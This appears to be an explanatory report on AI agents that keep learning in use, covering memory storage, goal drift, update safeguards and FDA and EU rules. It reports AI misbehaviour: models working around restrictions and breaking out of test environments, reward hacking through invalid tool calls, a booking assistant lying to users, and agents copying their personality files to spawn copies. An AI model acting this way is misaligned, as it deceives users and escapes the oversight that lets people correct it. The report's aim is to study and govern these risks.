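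Poor containment explains much of this behavior, but not all of it. At the UK institute, the connection was open on purpose, and the model still went beyond its task in about a fifth of the runs. In some of the October cases, models met a restriction and worked around it. The main problem in these cases was broad access combined with persistence.

Training seems to contribute to that persistence. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which the company knew that models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The experimental model's behaviour is instrumental in Butlin's sense. It supports the view that agents trained for results need different oversight from networks that only predict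 text, but it doesn't show whether oversight should also depend on who starts the run.

The problem went unnoticed for months even though people had arranged the tests and knew when they were running. Requiring a person to request each run is therefore a weak safeguard if nobody reads the result. Letting agents start themselves would probably make such failures more common, because an agent that wakes 48 times a day has more chances to make a mistake and fewer people expecting to see its work. But if an organisation already ignores its transcripts, letting the agent run on a timer changes less than giving it a password or an open internet connection.

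Claude Code's default settings are good evidence for the third position, that people find it hard to keep these checkpoints. In February 2026, users had to approve each action by default. Auto mode became the default in mid-August, only a few weeks after Anthropic disclosed the first incidents. Automatic approval may well be safer than a tired person clicking "OK", but the change shows how quickly a product can lose a human checkpoint.

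Cutting off internet access was a reasonable response for tests, but a company that sells an assistant for email and shopping can't do the same without removing most of what its customers pay for. It has to rely more on narrow permissions and on detecting problems quickly. Ritika Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies quickly restricted their agents after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not improved as fast as the agents' capabilities.

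## Whether learned changes can be read, limited and undone

Restricting what an agent can access limits the damage it can do but doesn't remove what it has learned. Suppose a clerk approves every small invoice an AI assistant handles for a month, and the assistant learns to pay invoices under $1,000 without asking. A supervisor can find and delete this lesson if the assistant saved it as a sentence in a notes file. If training put the lesson into the model's weights, it is spread across a vast number of them, none of which is specific to invoices.

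Both assistants have learned the same thing, and neither behaves like the version testers examined. But the supervisor can deal with the note in a minute and may never find the change in the weights. Some researchers therefore think that where a system stores what it learns matters more than whether it learns.

Subramani and Arike grade continual learners on three scales in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in their 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. Updates are bounded if they can't take the agent arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined. They are legible if people can read what changed. The third scale is whether memories belong to one copy of the agent or are shared by many. Subramani and Arike think the risks are much worse when updates are unbounded and illegible, and worse still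 when many copies share them.

### One lesson in three kinds of storage

Text memory is the easiest to manage because people already have tools for it. *Continual Learning in Token Space*, a set of notes on an article by the memory-software company Letta, lists some of them. People can save dated versions of a memory file, compare them, restore an old one, delete a line, or move the file to a different model.

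Reading a memory does not always reveal its effects, though. Liang and colleagues found that even full transcripts of harmless sessions made models act unsafely in later tasks, so an overseer could read a whole memory without knowing how it would affect the model. There may also be too much to read. *Prosaic Continual Learning* calculates how quickly notes would fill the memory of a model with a context window of a million tokens. If the model keeps half the window for its current task, does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, it fills the other half in 50 days. Those notes would be roughly 300,000 words long and take about 20 hours to read. A company with 1,000 such agents would need software to read their notes.

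A system can also store memories as activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every token and that the model uses when it processes later tokens. Software can save these numbers and load them into another session. If they came straight from a document, an overseer can read the document instead. Subramani and Arike mention a method called Cartridges, in which stored activations could correspond to a specific text. If a training program then adjusts the saved numbers to get better results, they may no longer match anything a person could read, but an overseer can still delete them as easily as any other file.

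Weights are the hardest to interpret. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives billions of small differences, and only tests can show what they do. *Thomson* (2026), about a model that its developers adapted for legal and other professional work, says testers of an updated model must establish both what it can do and what changed since the starting version. A developer can reverse the change exactly by restoring an older version, but then loses everything the system has learned since.

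An adapter makes it possible to undo some changes and keep others. The developer freezes the original weights W and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, it contains about 16.8 million of them. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the adapter contains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Nobody can read an adapter either, but a developer can undo the change by removing the adapter, which restores W exactly.

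| Where the learning is | Read it | Limit it | Reverse it | Stop it spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text memory | Yes, but its effects may be surprising | Cap the length and screen each note, though one note can have a large effect | Delete the note and any notes based on it | Give each user a separate file, though files are easy to copy |
| Stored activations | Only while they match a known text | Cap the size, though effects are hard to predict | Delete the saved numbers | Keep each user's store separate |
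| Adapter | No | Cap the size, though effects are hard to predict | Remove the adapter | Keep each customer's adapter separate |
| All the weights | No | Cap the distance from the tested version, though effects are hard to predict | Restore an older version and lose later lessons | Hold back the release, because afterwards every user has the change |

The type of storage largely determines whether people can read and reverse a change, but how far the change spreads depends more on which agents share the memory. If 1,000 agents read the same notes file, the invoice rule can reach all of them as quickly as a new set of weights would.

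### Three routes to a changed goal

An agent's behavior can change while its goals stay the same. The assistant that pays invoices without asking may still be trying to help the accounts department. Subramani and Arike worry more about changes to an agent's goals and values, which they think could happen through its work, reflection, or contact with other copies of itself.

A developer who trains a model can choose the tasks, remove those that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. An agent that learns on the job gets whatever tasks its users bring. Subramani and Arike compare learning on the job to an extra phase of training in which the objective is to do well at the job. Work can change people in a similar way. People whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others.

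This route has the best evidence. Composer's invalid tool calls and the booking assistant that lied to simulated users both resulted from training on users' reactions. Subramani and Arike also cite a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. But these cases show changed behaviour on the rewarded task, which may be only a habit. Emergent misalignment looks more like a change of goals because the bad behaviour extended to unrelated subjects. However, researchers chose the training data for those experiments.

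An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. Richard Ngo uses "value systematization" for when an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, a person with ordinary moral intuitions may become a utilitarian and care mainly about maximising welfare. This can lead to conclusions many people welcome, such as concern for animals, or to ones almost everyone finds atrocious, such as killing people to end all suffering.

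Subramani and Arike list several things that could make an agent reflect on its goals. Two of its goals may conflict, as honesty and helpfulness sometimes do. It may face a situation where human preferences are unclear. Its developer may want it to reflect, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude expresses the hope that Claude will endorse its values after careful thought. It may also change its mind about what exists. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and inferred from this that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's.

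An agent that saves conclusions like these can act on them for months and, if it shares its memory, pass them to other copies.

The support for this route is mostly reasoning and analogies with philosophers. Subramani and Arike say that several other researchers disagree with them about what would trigger value systematization, since an agent could think about how to do a task without asking whether the task is worth doing. Subramani and Arike reply that thinking about methods often involves questioning smaller goals, but concede that it's less obvious whether the questioning would reach an agent's most general goals. They also think good training could plausibly instil values that reflection never dramatically overrides.

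The remaining route is spread from one copy to another. Adele Lopez has described "spiral personas", characters that chatbots adopted. These personas encouraged users to bring them up in other chats, share prompts that would recreate them, and post descriptions of them online. They relied on people to carry them between copies, but with shared memory or shared weights, one copy could influence the others directly. Alex Mallen argues that a goal of gaining long-term influence would be especially likely to spread, because it gives an agent a reason to shape later copies.

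Subramani and Arike give no example of a harmful goal spreading through shared memory, though there is some evidence of spread through people. Their early example of shared memory is a group of coding agents that use one instruction file.

The routes could also combine. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* describes an agent that picks up a bad goal in one kind of task, makes it lasting through reflection, and passes it to other copies of itself. The full sequence is less likely than any single step, but a system with many copies gives it many chances to occur.

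A commenter pointed out that the list omits wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward. According to a reply on the post's behalf, wireheading deserved a mention but was less central, because it can also happen in ordinary training and an agent that learns while in use doesn't necessarily have access to its reward.

### Whether notes can replace learning in the weights

Restricting agents to text memory would make all three routes easier to watch. Developers are more likely to accept that restriction if agents can learn most of what they need from text.

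The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), thinks written notes can't teach some skills. He imagines a series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one reads the notes left by earlier students, tries to play, and adds to the notes. However many students take a turn, the notes won't enable the next one to play well at the first attempt. Patel expects many workplace skills to be like this. According to Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with an earlier post by Patel that called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem".

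Some of Patel's examples have an easier solution. He had complained that a model learned his writing style only after he rewrote its work, then lost what it had learned when the session ended. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replied that Patel could give the model a set of examples at the start. Patel also complained that Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of their conversation left out the reason for it. This problem is harder to solve because whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter later.

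In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes reserves "real" continual learning for processes that can develop new ways of thinking, each building on the last. His example is a country's worth of human geniuses sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years, who would come out with new fields of science. He doesn't think language models with fixed weights could do this, however much text they could read.

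He proposes a test. Developers would train a model on data that contains no linear algebra and nothing derived from it, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books:

1. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices.
2. A model produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. A later layer can build on an earlier one, but not the other way round.
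3. If the subject needs more steps than the layers allow, the model can't understand the textbook while it produces one token.
4. The model can write down its progress, but when it produces the next token, it reads those notes with the same weights as before. To Byrnes, the notes are just more textbook that it doesn't understand.

When a person studies the same books for several weeks, her brain changes as she reads, so a page that made no sense in the first week can make sense in the third.

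One commenter disputed the fourth step, arguing that a model could write an explanation designed for its own early layers, and that the activations from it could have much the same effect as new weights. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write better explanations and to notice when one had failed. Later in the exchange, the commenter found this a bit less plausible, but still plausible. The commenter also thought AI could automate AI research without learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics.

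Nobody had run the linear algebra test when Byrnes proposed it. One observation he offered as indirect support was that language models had not brought new concepts to mathematics. He made that observation before the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* accepts that notes don't make a model more intelligent, but argues that they don't have to. Notes can give the model the information it needs about its particular job, and the developer can improve its general abilities with a new release every few months. The new model inherits the old one's notes and condenses them.

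How much text this requires depends on what an agent has to remember. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens can hold at most half an hour of computer use as screenshots, and that eight months would need 10 billion tokens. If text and audio are enough, several months might fit in about 40 million tokens. The budget in *Prosaic Continual Learning* is much smaller because the model keeps only one token of notes for every 500 tokens of work.

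The two sides disagree less about ordinary office work than they seem to. Byrnes thinks that someone who had read as much code as a language model could do an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new. If so, notes about a company's files and preferences could be enough for many jobs, and changes to the weights would matter mostly for work that requires new concepts. Unlike the saxophone student, who started with no skill, an office assistant starts with a great deal of knowledge.

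Researchers can test some of this directly. Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods, from prompting to further training, in four situations: a move to a new subject, a change in facts, gradual change over time, and an agent that builds up a record of its work. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives a system a series of related problems that reward the use of earlier experience, and accepts any combination of model and learning method. A developer could use such a benchmark to measure how much keeping memory in text would reduce performance.

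If text proves good enough for most jobs, Subramani and Arike think companies will probably not offer agents with unbounded, opaque updates to the public. Companies might keep such agents for their own research and release tested snapshots. But Subramani and Arike expect open-source developers to release unbounded versions, and a large difference in ability could push other companies to follow.

Text could also become harder to read. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write notes that help later sessions, with a penalty for length, and warns that this could produce very dense, obscure notes. An overseer would then be unable to understand notes that the model could still use. What a system learns could also move from text into weights, if it took notes during the day and trained on them at night. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* describes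 tests of a related idea, that learning from context can help a system target its weight updates and so forget less.

### How Cursor checks Composer's updates

Composer's weights change as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues report that each new version must pass tests that include Cursor's own CursorBench.

The schedule is fast partly because training works best on data from the version that Cursor is about to update. Older data makes training harder and increases the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A day-long safety test would delay each version by nearly five cycles. Cursor could instead run slow tests on one version a week, but about 33 others would reach users in between.

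Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their code doesn't work. Cursor treats each trick as a bug report. For example, after discovering the invalid tool calls, it began counting them as failures instead of discarding them.

This argument is reasonable for code, where people can see most failures, but weaker when the user can't see what went wrong, as with the simulated customers whose bookings had failed. Monitoring also depends on choosing the right things to measure. Cursor could catch Composer's habit of asking questions because it already had a reason to track how often the model edited code.

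Jackson and colleagues expect that users will give feedback less often as agents take on longer tasks, but that the feedback will be more informative because it will concern finished work. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations. Each version would need its own tests, and fewer people would use it and notice problems.

### Safeguards and their costs

The drift limits that Barez proposed would also stop an agent from learning anything useful that required a large change. A limit on the amount of change doesn't control what the agent learns. Developers often remove dangerous material from training data, but an agent that keeps learning can pick up the same material while in use. An attacker could supply that material one harmless-looking piece at a time. If the agent keeps its memory as text, a filter can check what it has retained as well as what it has read.

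Update logs are a less demanding safeguard. A useful log for the accounts assistant would record when it saved the invoice rule, which conversations led to it and which later notes relied on it. *SoftModel* (2026) describes an experimental network that extends its own structure while in use and keeps an audit trail for every decision. For a system with fixed weights, the log should also cover its settings. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) explains that memory defaults, instructions and access to information can change what such a system does across sessions. Logs need storage, take time to read and can reduce privacy.

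Developers can also keep a stable part separate from the part that learns, for example by freezing the main weights and letting only notes or adapters change. This makes changes easier to remove, and it is often cheaper than giving each user a private set of weights, because a server is efficient when it uses one set of weights for many conversations at once. Patel estimates that the best number of simultaneous conversations for a model like DeepSeek V3 is over 2,400, and that one person with private weights might get 100 times less out of the same computing power. If full weight updates turn out to be necessary, private versions will mostly suit large organisations, and other users will probably have to share.

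Sharing weights again allows harmful changes to spread. Patel asks how a company that pools lessons from all its users would stop one user from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also warns of such data poisoning, and of systems accidentally losing their safety training.

Another proposal is to keep retraining the system on its intended character, meaning the values and manner its developer wants it to have. Subramani and Arike suggest a small amount each day before the updated system goes back into use, on a cycle like Cursor's. Suppose a day's work adds d points to some measure of unwanted behaviour, and retraining at night removes a fraction r of the total. If the total is x after one night, it is

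x′ = (1 − r)(x + d)

after the next, and it settles at d(1 − r)/r. If d is 1 and retraining removes half of the total, the system stays about 1 point away from its intended character. If retraining removes only a tenth, it ends up 9 points away. The safeguard can therefore keep drift within bounds without removing it completely, but only for behaviour that the retraining covers. It could also erase useful skills, and Subramani and Arike say it's unclear whether methods that teach an agent new skills efficiently will work as well for its values.

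Some safeguards control when a system may learn. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest gates that allow an update only under certain conditions, and circuit breakers that pause learning or roll it back when the system becomes less predictable. O'Brien (2026), in *Who Governs What an Agent Learns?*, wants mechanisms that make an agent's freedom to act depend on an approved world model. Subramani and Arike describe a learning method that withholds an update until a monitor has approved the output, and they expect this to reduce ability only slightly. However, a system that learned nothing from rejected outputs might find a way to avoid bad scores, as Composer did with invalid tool calls.

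Rollback is a backup in case the other safeguards fail. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte. If a company saved a new version of a single shared model every five hours, 90 days of versions would take up 432 terabytes. A large company could afford that, but a million private models would need a million terabytes for one copy of each. Half a million tokens of notes take up about two megabytes, so a million users' files of that size would fit in about two terabytes.

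Deciding how much to undo is harder. If the assistant saved the invoice rule on day 10 and the supervisor finds it on day 90, going back to day 9 would erase 80 days of good notes. Deleting only the rule might leave behind notes based on it, such as one saying that a certain supplier's invoices never need checking. With a good log, the supervisor can find and remove those too. A rollback won't recover payments the assistant has already made.

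### What overseers could gain

Continual learning could also make some parts of oversight easier. A monitor that sees only an agent's current actions and written reasoning can't see what the agent learned last week. If the agent stores what it learns in text notes, the monitor can read those too. One commenter on Subramani and Arike's post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember might be better evidence of its values than its outputs, because it would be harder to fake. That would depend on whether the notes accurately reflected what influenced the agent, which Subramani and Arike expect to become a separate research subject.

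Faults could also be easier to correct. If an agent misunderstands a new situation, its developer could quickly retrain it for that situation. Subramani and Arike think this could be more robust than adding another line to the agent's instructions. Cursor's two repairs to Composer show that a company can act on such faults when it already has the training system. But a developer can introduce a new fault just as quickly, so faster repairs don't reduce the need for tests.

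Agents with a record of their past might also give better accounts of what they did. Developers often remove a model's reasoning from its context after it answers, and may truncate long conversations. A model that is later asked why it acted as it did may therefore no longer have the relevant information. A detailed memory would solve that problem if the agent was honest and the memory accurate.

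The features that make text convenient for overseers also make it easy to copy. A new model can inherit its predecessor's notes, including the bad ones, so replacing a model doesn't remove what the old one wrote. Different models can react very differently to the same note, so testers need to examine the new model together with the inherited file.

An agent might also copy the files that define its personality and start new agents with them, a scenario by the writer Egg Syntax that Subramani and Arike discuss. The agent wouldn't need to steal any weights, because another copy of the same model, or perhaps a similar model, could read the files. Subramani and Arike say that in this respect text may be more dangerous than learning in the weights. They still worry more about opaque memories that many copies share, because overseers couldn't easily detect what was spreading through them.

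## How law and regulators treat systems that change in use

A company that can read, limit and reverse what its AI system learns still has to know which changes it may make on its own and which an outsider must check first. Medical regulators faced this question years before assistants with memory went on sale.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before doctors can use them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A maker who changes it significantly generally has to apply again. This works for a network that no longer learns, but the maker of a system that changed significantly every day would generally have to apply every day.

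### Locked and adaptive algorithms

In April 2019, the FDA published a discussion paper that distinguished "locked" algorithms from "adaptive" ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result whenever it receives the same input, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. This nearly matches the definition of a frozen system. An adaptive algorithm learns from new data during use, without anyone modifying it by hand, so its output may differ from the one the FDA cleared, according to an article on JD Supra. Hogan Lovells' *An intelligent approach for regulating medical device AI* (2019) reports that the FDA had cleared or approved only locked algorithms until then.

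FDA slides published in *The Unique Regulatory Legal and Practical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Food and Drug Law Institute, 2019) show a spectrum from locked algorithms that people update occasionally to algorithms that adapt continuously. Along the spectrum, updates become more frequent and computers take over the updating from people. Cursor's Composer, which gets new weights every few hours but only after tests, would be somewhere in the middle.

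The FDA therefore viewed the technology as differing by degrees, but its rules still required a new review after any significant change. To address this, it proposed approving some changes in advance. Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019) quotes the agency's warning that it might need new powers from Congress to do so. Congress granted those powers in December 2022.

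### What a change control plan contains

The FDA calls its solution a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

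1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and how often it will happen. It also states whether people or software will make the change, and whether every device will get the same one.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the scores that a new version must reach.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

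The FDA recommends that a maker's plan for changing a device include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA allows continuous learning in principle and suggests that makers set boundaries on what automatic updates can do. If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it.

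One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure or other signals suggest a dangerous change. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, the new version's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points.

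A retrained version gives far fewer false alarms and detects 89% of emergencies in tests. To be 95% confident that its true sensitivity is above 88%, the maker needs records of about 2,650 emergencies. If the maker has them, it can release the update, change the label and inform users without asking the FDA.

The plan compares each new version with the original device, not with the version before it. If each version were compared with the last and could be two points worse, ten updates could reduce the sensitivity from 90% to 70%. Comparison with the original keeps the limit at 88% however many updates there are, so the plan works as a drift bound for this one measure. The bound is imperfect because a version with a true sensitivity of exactly 88% would have about a 5% chance of passing. If the maker tested 20 such versions, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed, so frequent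 updates need stricter tests.

In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained monitor can also predict an emergency before it begins. A plan covers only the changes its maker anticipated, and this wasn't one of them. The maker therefore needs a new authorisation before selling the monitor for that purpose, even if the change is an improvement.

According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the maker of Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung disease, updated it under an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly identifies), and do no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

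### Few plans and mostly locked devices

Most AI devices authorised by the FDA don't have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share among devices from 2024, 28 of 168 (16.7%).

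The counts are hard to reconcile, partly because the FDA's records are inconsistent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, and for nine of them the agency's database did not match its published summary of the device. Use of these plans was growing, as the FDA had cleared 22 of the 34 devices in 2025.

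A device with a plan doesn't necessarily learn continuously. MedTech Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices on the market were locked. In October 2026, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues wrote in *AEGIS* that this was still generally true, although the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning. Makers have mostly used plans to replace one locked model with another.

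Regulators are also poorly equipped to notice slow changes. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices, which found that the FDA's reporting system doesn't capture gradual loss of accuracy. If a monitor slowly goes from missing 10% of emergencies to 15%, there may be no single event that anyone has to report. The public summaries of the 34 radiology devices didn't mention continuous monitoring or specify how much drift would lead to retraining.

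AEGIS is a program that applies such rules automatically. In a test with a model that predicts sepsis, a retrained version detected 70.2% of cases, above the minimum of 66%. But the original had detected 72.3% and the permitted drop was 1.5 points, so AEGIS referred the new version to clinicians. A separate alarm covers the version already in use, because a retrained model can pass its tests while the released one is failing. AEGIS could reliably tell that patients came from a different hospital in batches of about 500, but not in batches of 25. An assistant that learns separately from each user may never produce enough data for this kind of check. AEGIS also detects only changes in the patients' data, not changes in how those data relate to their health.

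### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, which writes text or creates images. MedTech Dive reported that no device then on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a request for early input, not draft guidance or a change of policy.

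*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) suggests judging risk on two scales, the harm that a wrong output could do and how independently the device acts. The second scale has four steps, from giving information to acting with no supervision. A chatbot could move along it within a single conversation, for example by starting with general facts about chest pain and ending by telling the patient to go to hospital.

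Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two proposals that could apply beyond medicine. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. It also asks how makers should detect changes to a general model that another company supplies. A supplier's update to its model could change how a hospital's diagnostic assistant behaves, even if the assistant's maker did nothing. Suppliers might give the FDA confidential information about their models, which device makers could refer to in their own applications.

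Under existing rules, a design change triggers new checks. Lenz sees a difficulty with this because a generative system may change or drift continuously, with no single change to trigger them. She also says the FDA has previously offered to accept uncertainty in exchange for monitoring but has been reluctant to do so. The proposal would still be a major change from treating approval as a judgement about a finished product.

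### Learning systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers frozen and learning systems with a single definition. It defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Because of the word "may", a system that never learns in use still qualifies. The definition fits the view that frozen and learning systems differ in degree.

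The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. If these systems continue to learn after they go on sale, Article 15 also requires their makers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose a hiring tool ranks graduates of one university highly, an employer hires more of them, and the tool then learns from the list of people hired. Its earlier bias could then count as evidence that these graduates are better. The Article 15 rule is one of the few in law that directly address the feedback loops that Perdomo and colleagues studied, though it covers only biased outputs.

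Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must pass another after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the maker fixed in advance and documented in the first assessment.

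This resembles the FDA's plans, but the Act is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a maker must describe the permitted changes. The Act also doesn't specify whether saving notes counts as continuing to learn, so the disagreement between Barez and Pacchiardi about definitions could become a legal one. A company that counts only changes to the weights as learning might conclude that an assistant with stored memory doesn't learn.

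Uncertainty about updates encourages makers to sell frozen models. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead them to do so, even where an adaptive model could keep up with changes in patients and clinical practice. The reform would add change control plans to the EU's separate law on medical devices, but again only for changes the maker can foresee.

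The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most of its high-risk rules and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these deadlines to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

### General-purpose models and agents

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed separate duties on suppliers of general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the supplier must then assess and reduce that risk. Many suppliers follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

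The Code requires suppliers to monitor their models after release and update their safety reports when a model's abilities change materially, including through further training or access to new tools. For its most capable models, a supplier must provide a new report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. Adding a payment tool to a frozen model could therefore require a new report. These rules take some account of the third position.

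The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The model's supplier must meet the duties for general-purpose models, and the company that builds an agent from the model is responsible for the finished system, with the strictest duties if its purpose is high-risk. A customer who retrains a model can also become responsible as a supplier, but under the Commission's guidelines this generally happens only if the retraining uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Notes that an agent saves don't count toward this threshold, even over years, because saving them doesn't retrain the model.

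Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that compute thresholds of this sort, which California's SB 53 also uses, will become less reliable if models gain abilities from their users. Two copies of a model with the same training compute could have very different abilities a year later. He writes that if every copy learns from its own user, there will be at least as many models as users, which could be "the nail in the coffin" for rules based on models. That seems too strong for assistants that store what they learn in notes, because they still share one network, and a dangerous ability in that network would be in every copy.

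### Reviews before release and periodic inspections

Other governments have focused on release. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before they are released, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A month is a reasonable time to test a model that will then stay the same for four months, but Composer's five-hour cycle could produce 144 versions in that time.

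For this kind of review, a system that learns in use is fundamentally different from a frozen one, because it will change after officials examine it. Even with a frozen model, officials can't tell from the review what customers will build around it.

Patel wants governments to inspect AI companies every month or quarter. He thinks there will no longer be a distinct period between training and use once models update every day. He also expects delays before release to put companies at a greater competitive disadvantage. According to Patel, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. If models learned mainly from their users, waiting four months would mean losing four months of learning to a competitor.

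Periodic inspections would fit continuous change better, but the failure rate could rise a lot between them. In the earlier drift example, at Composer's pace, the upper bound on that rate would rise from 0.1% to about 1.5% in a month and 4.4% in a quarter. Inspectors could look at how the company tests and reverses its updates instead of testing every version. A single bad note could still cause harm the day after an inspection.

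Patel also cites continual learning as a reason not to create a permanent safety regime now, since the technology may look very different in a year. The device rules show that the risk of outdated law is real. The FDA wrote its discussion paper in 2019 and didn't get the necessary powers until late 2022. But a regulator can write a rule that adapts, as the EU's Code does by linking new reports to changes in a model's abilities.

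Periodic inspections can also complement pre-release reviews. If a new model could help people make biological weapons on its first day in use, an inspection two months later would be too late. Inspections are more useful for behaviour that develops gradually, such as the habits Composer learned from its users.

### Who is responsible for a learned change

In an example from Wilf-Townsend, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race. An insurance software company then retrains the model for its customers, and an insurance agent, over months of use, unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent may have no way of recognising the change, and the developer, who understood the risks, no longer controls the model.

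He says this problem also affects proposals to regulate AI companies as organisations rather than each model. A company could have excellent procedures during development and still lose control of important changes later. Regulators might respond by monitoring individual copies of a model, but this could expose users' private conversations. They could also limit how developers let their models learn, which would put the duty on the people who best understand the system.

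*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem from the third position. An AI system can become more capable through more computation during use, better surrounding software, or access to restricted data, even if its model never learns. For example, Google's Big Sleep found a previously unknown software flaw by combining a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. A developer that tested the model without these tools could have underestimated what it could do with them.

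They want developers to ask what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, because its absolute limit may be impossible to find. Companies that build much more capable systems from a general model would take some responsibility for testing them. For agents, regulators could also focus on access limits, identifiers and rules for how agents interact. Cloud providers might watch for unusual patterns of computation, but Goemans and colleagues say privacy, cost and the law may make this impractical.

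One objection is that the underlying model still limits what an agent can do, so regulators should concentrate on the few companies that train the best models. Goemans and colleagues agree that rules for models remain important but want other rules to supplement them. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some responsibility moved to its customers. But their argument is hard to dismiss because the same model can draft an email in a chat window and run thousands of commands inside an agent.

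### Plans for changes nobody can list

A change control plan works best for a system with a narrow job, a clear measure of success and a maker that controls every update. An assistant that only processes invoices could meet these conditions. Its plan might allow it to learn suppliers' names and invoice layouts, but not to change the rule on when a payment needs approval. The maker could test each update on the same set of invoices and compare the results with those of the original version.

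A general assistant like Dots is much harder to cover. Its maker can't know whether a user will teach it to book trains, edit a novel or run a payroll, so it can't list the changes or set a pass mark for each. Lenz makes a similar point about generative medical devices, saying that the FDA's paper discusses how to measure their performance but not how makers should define the requirements to measure it against.

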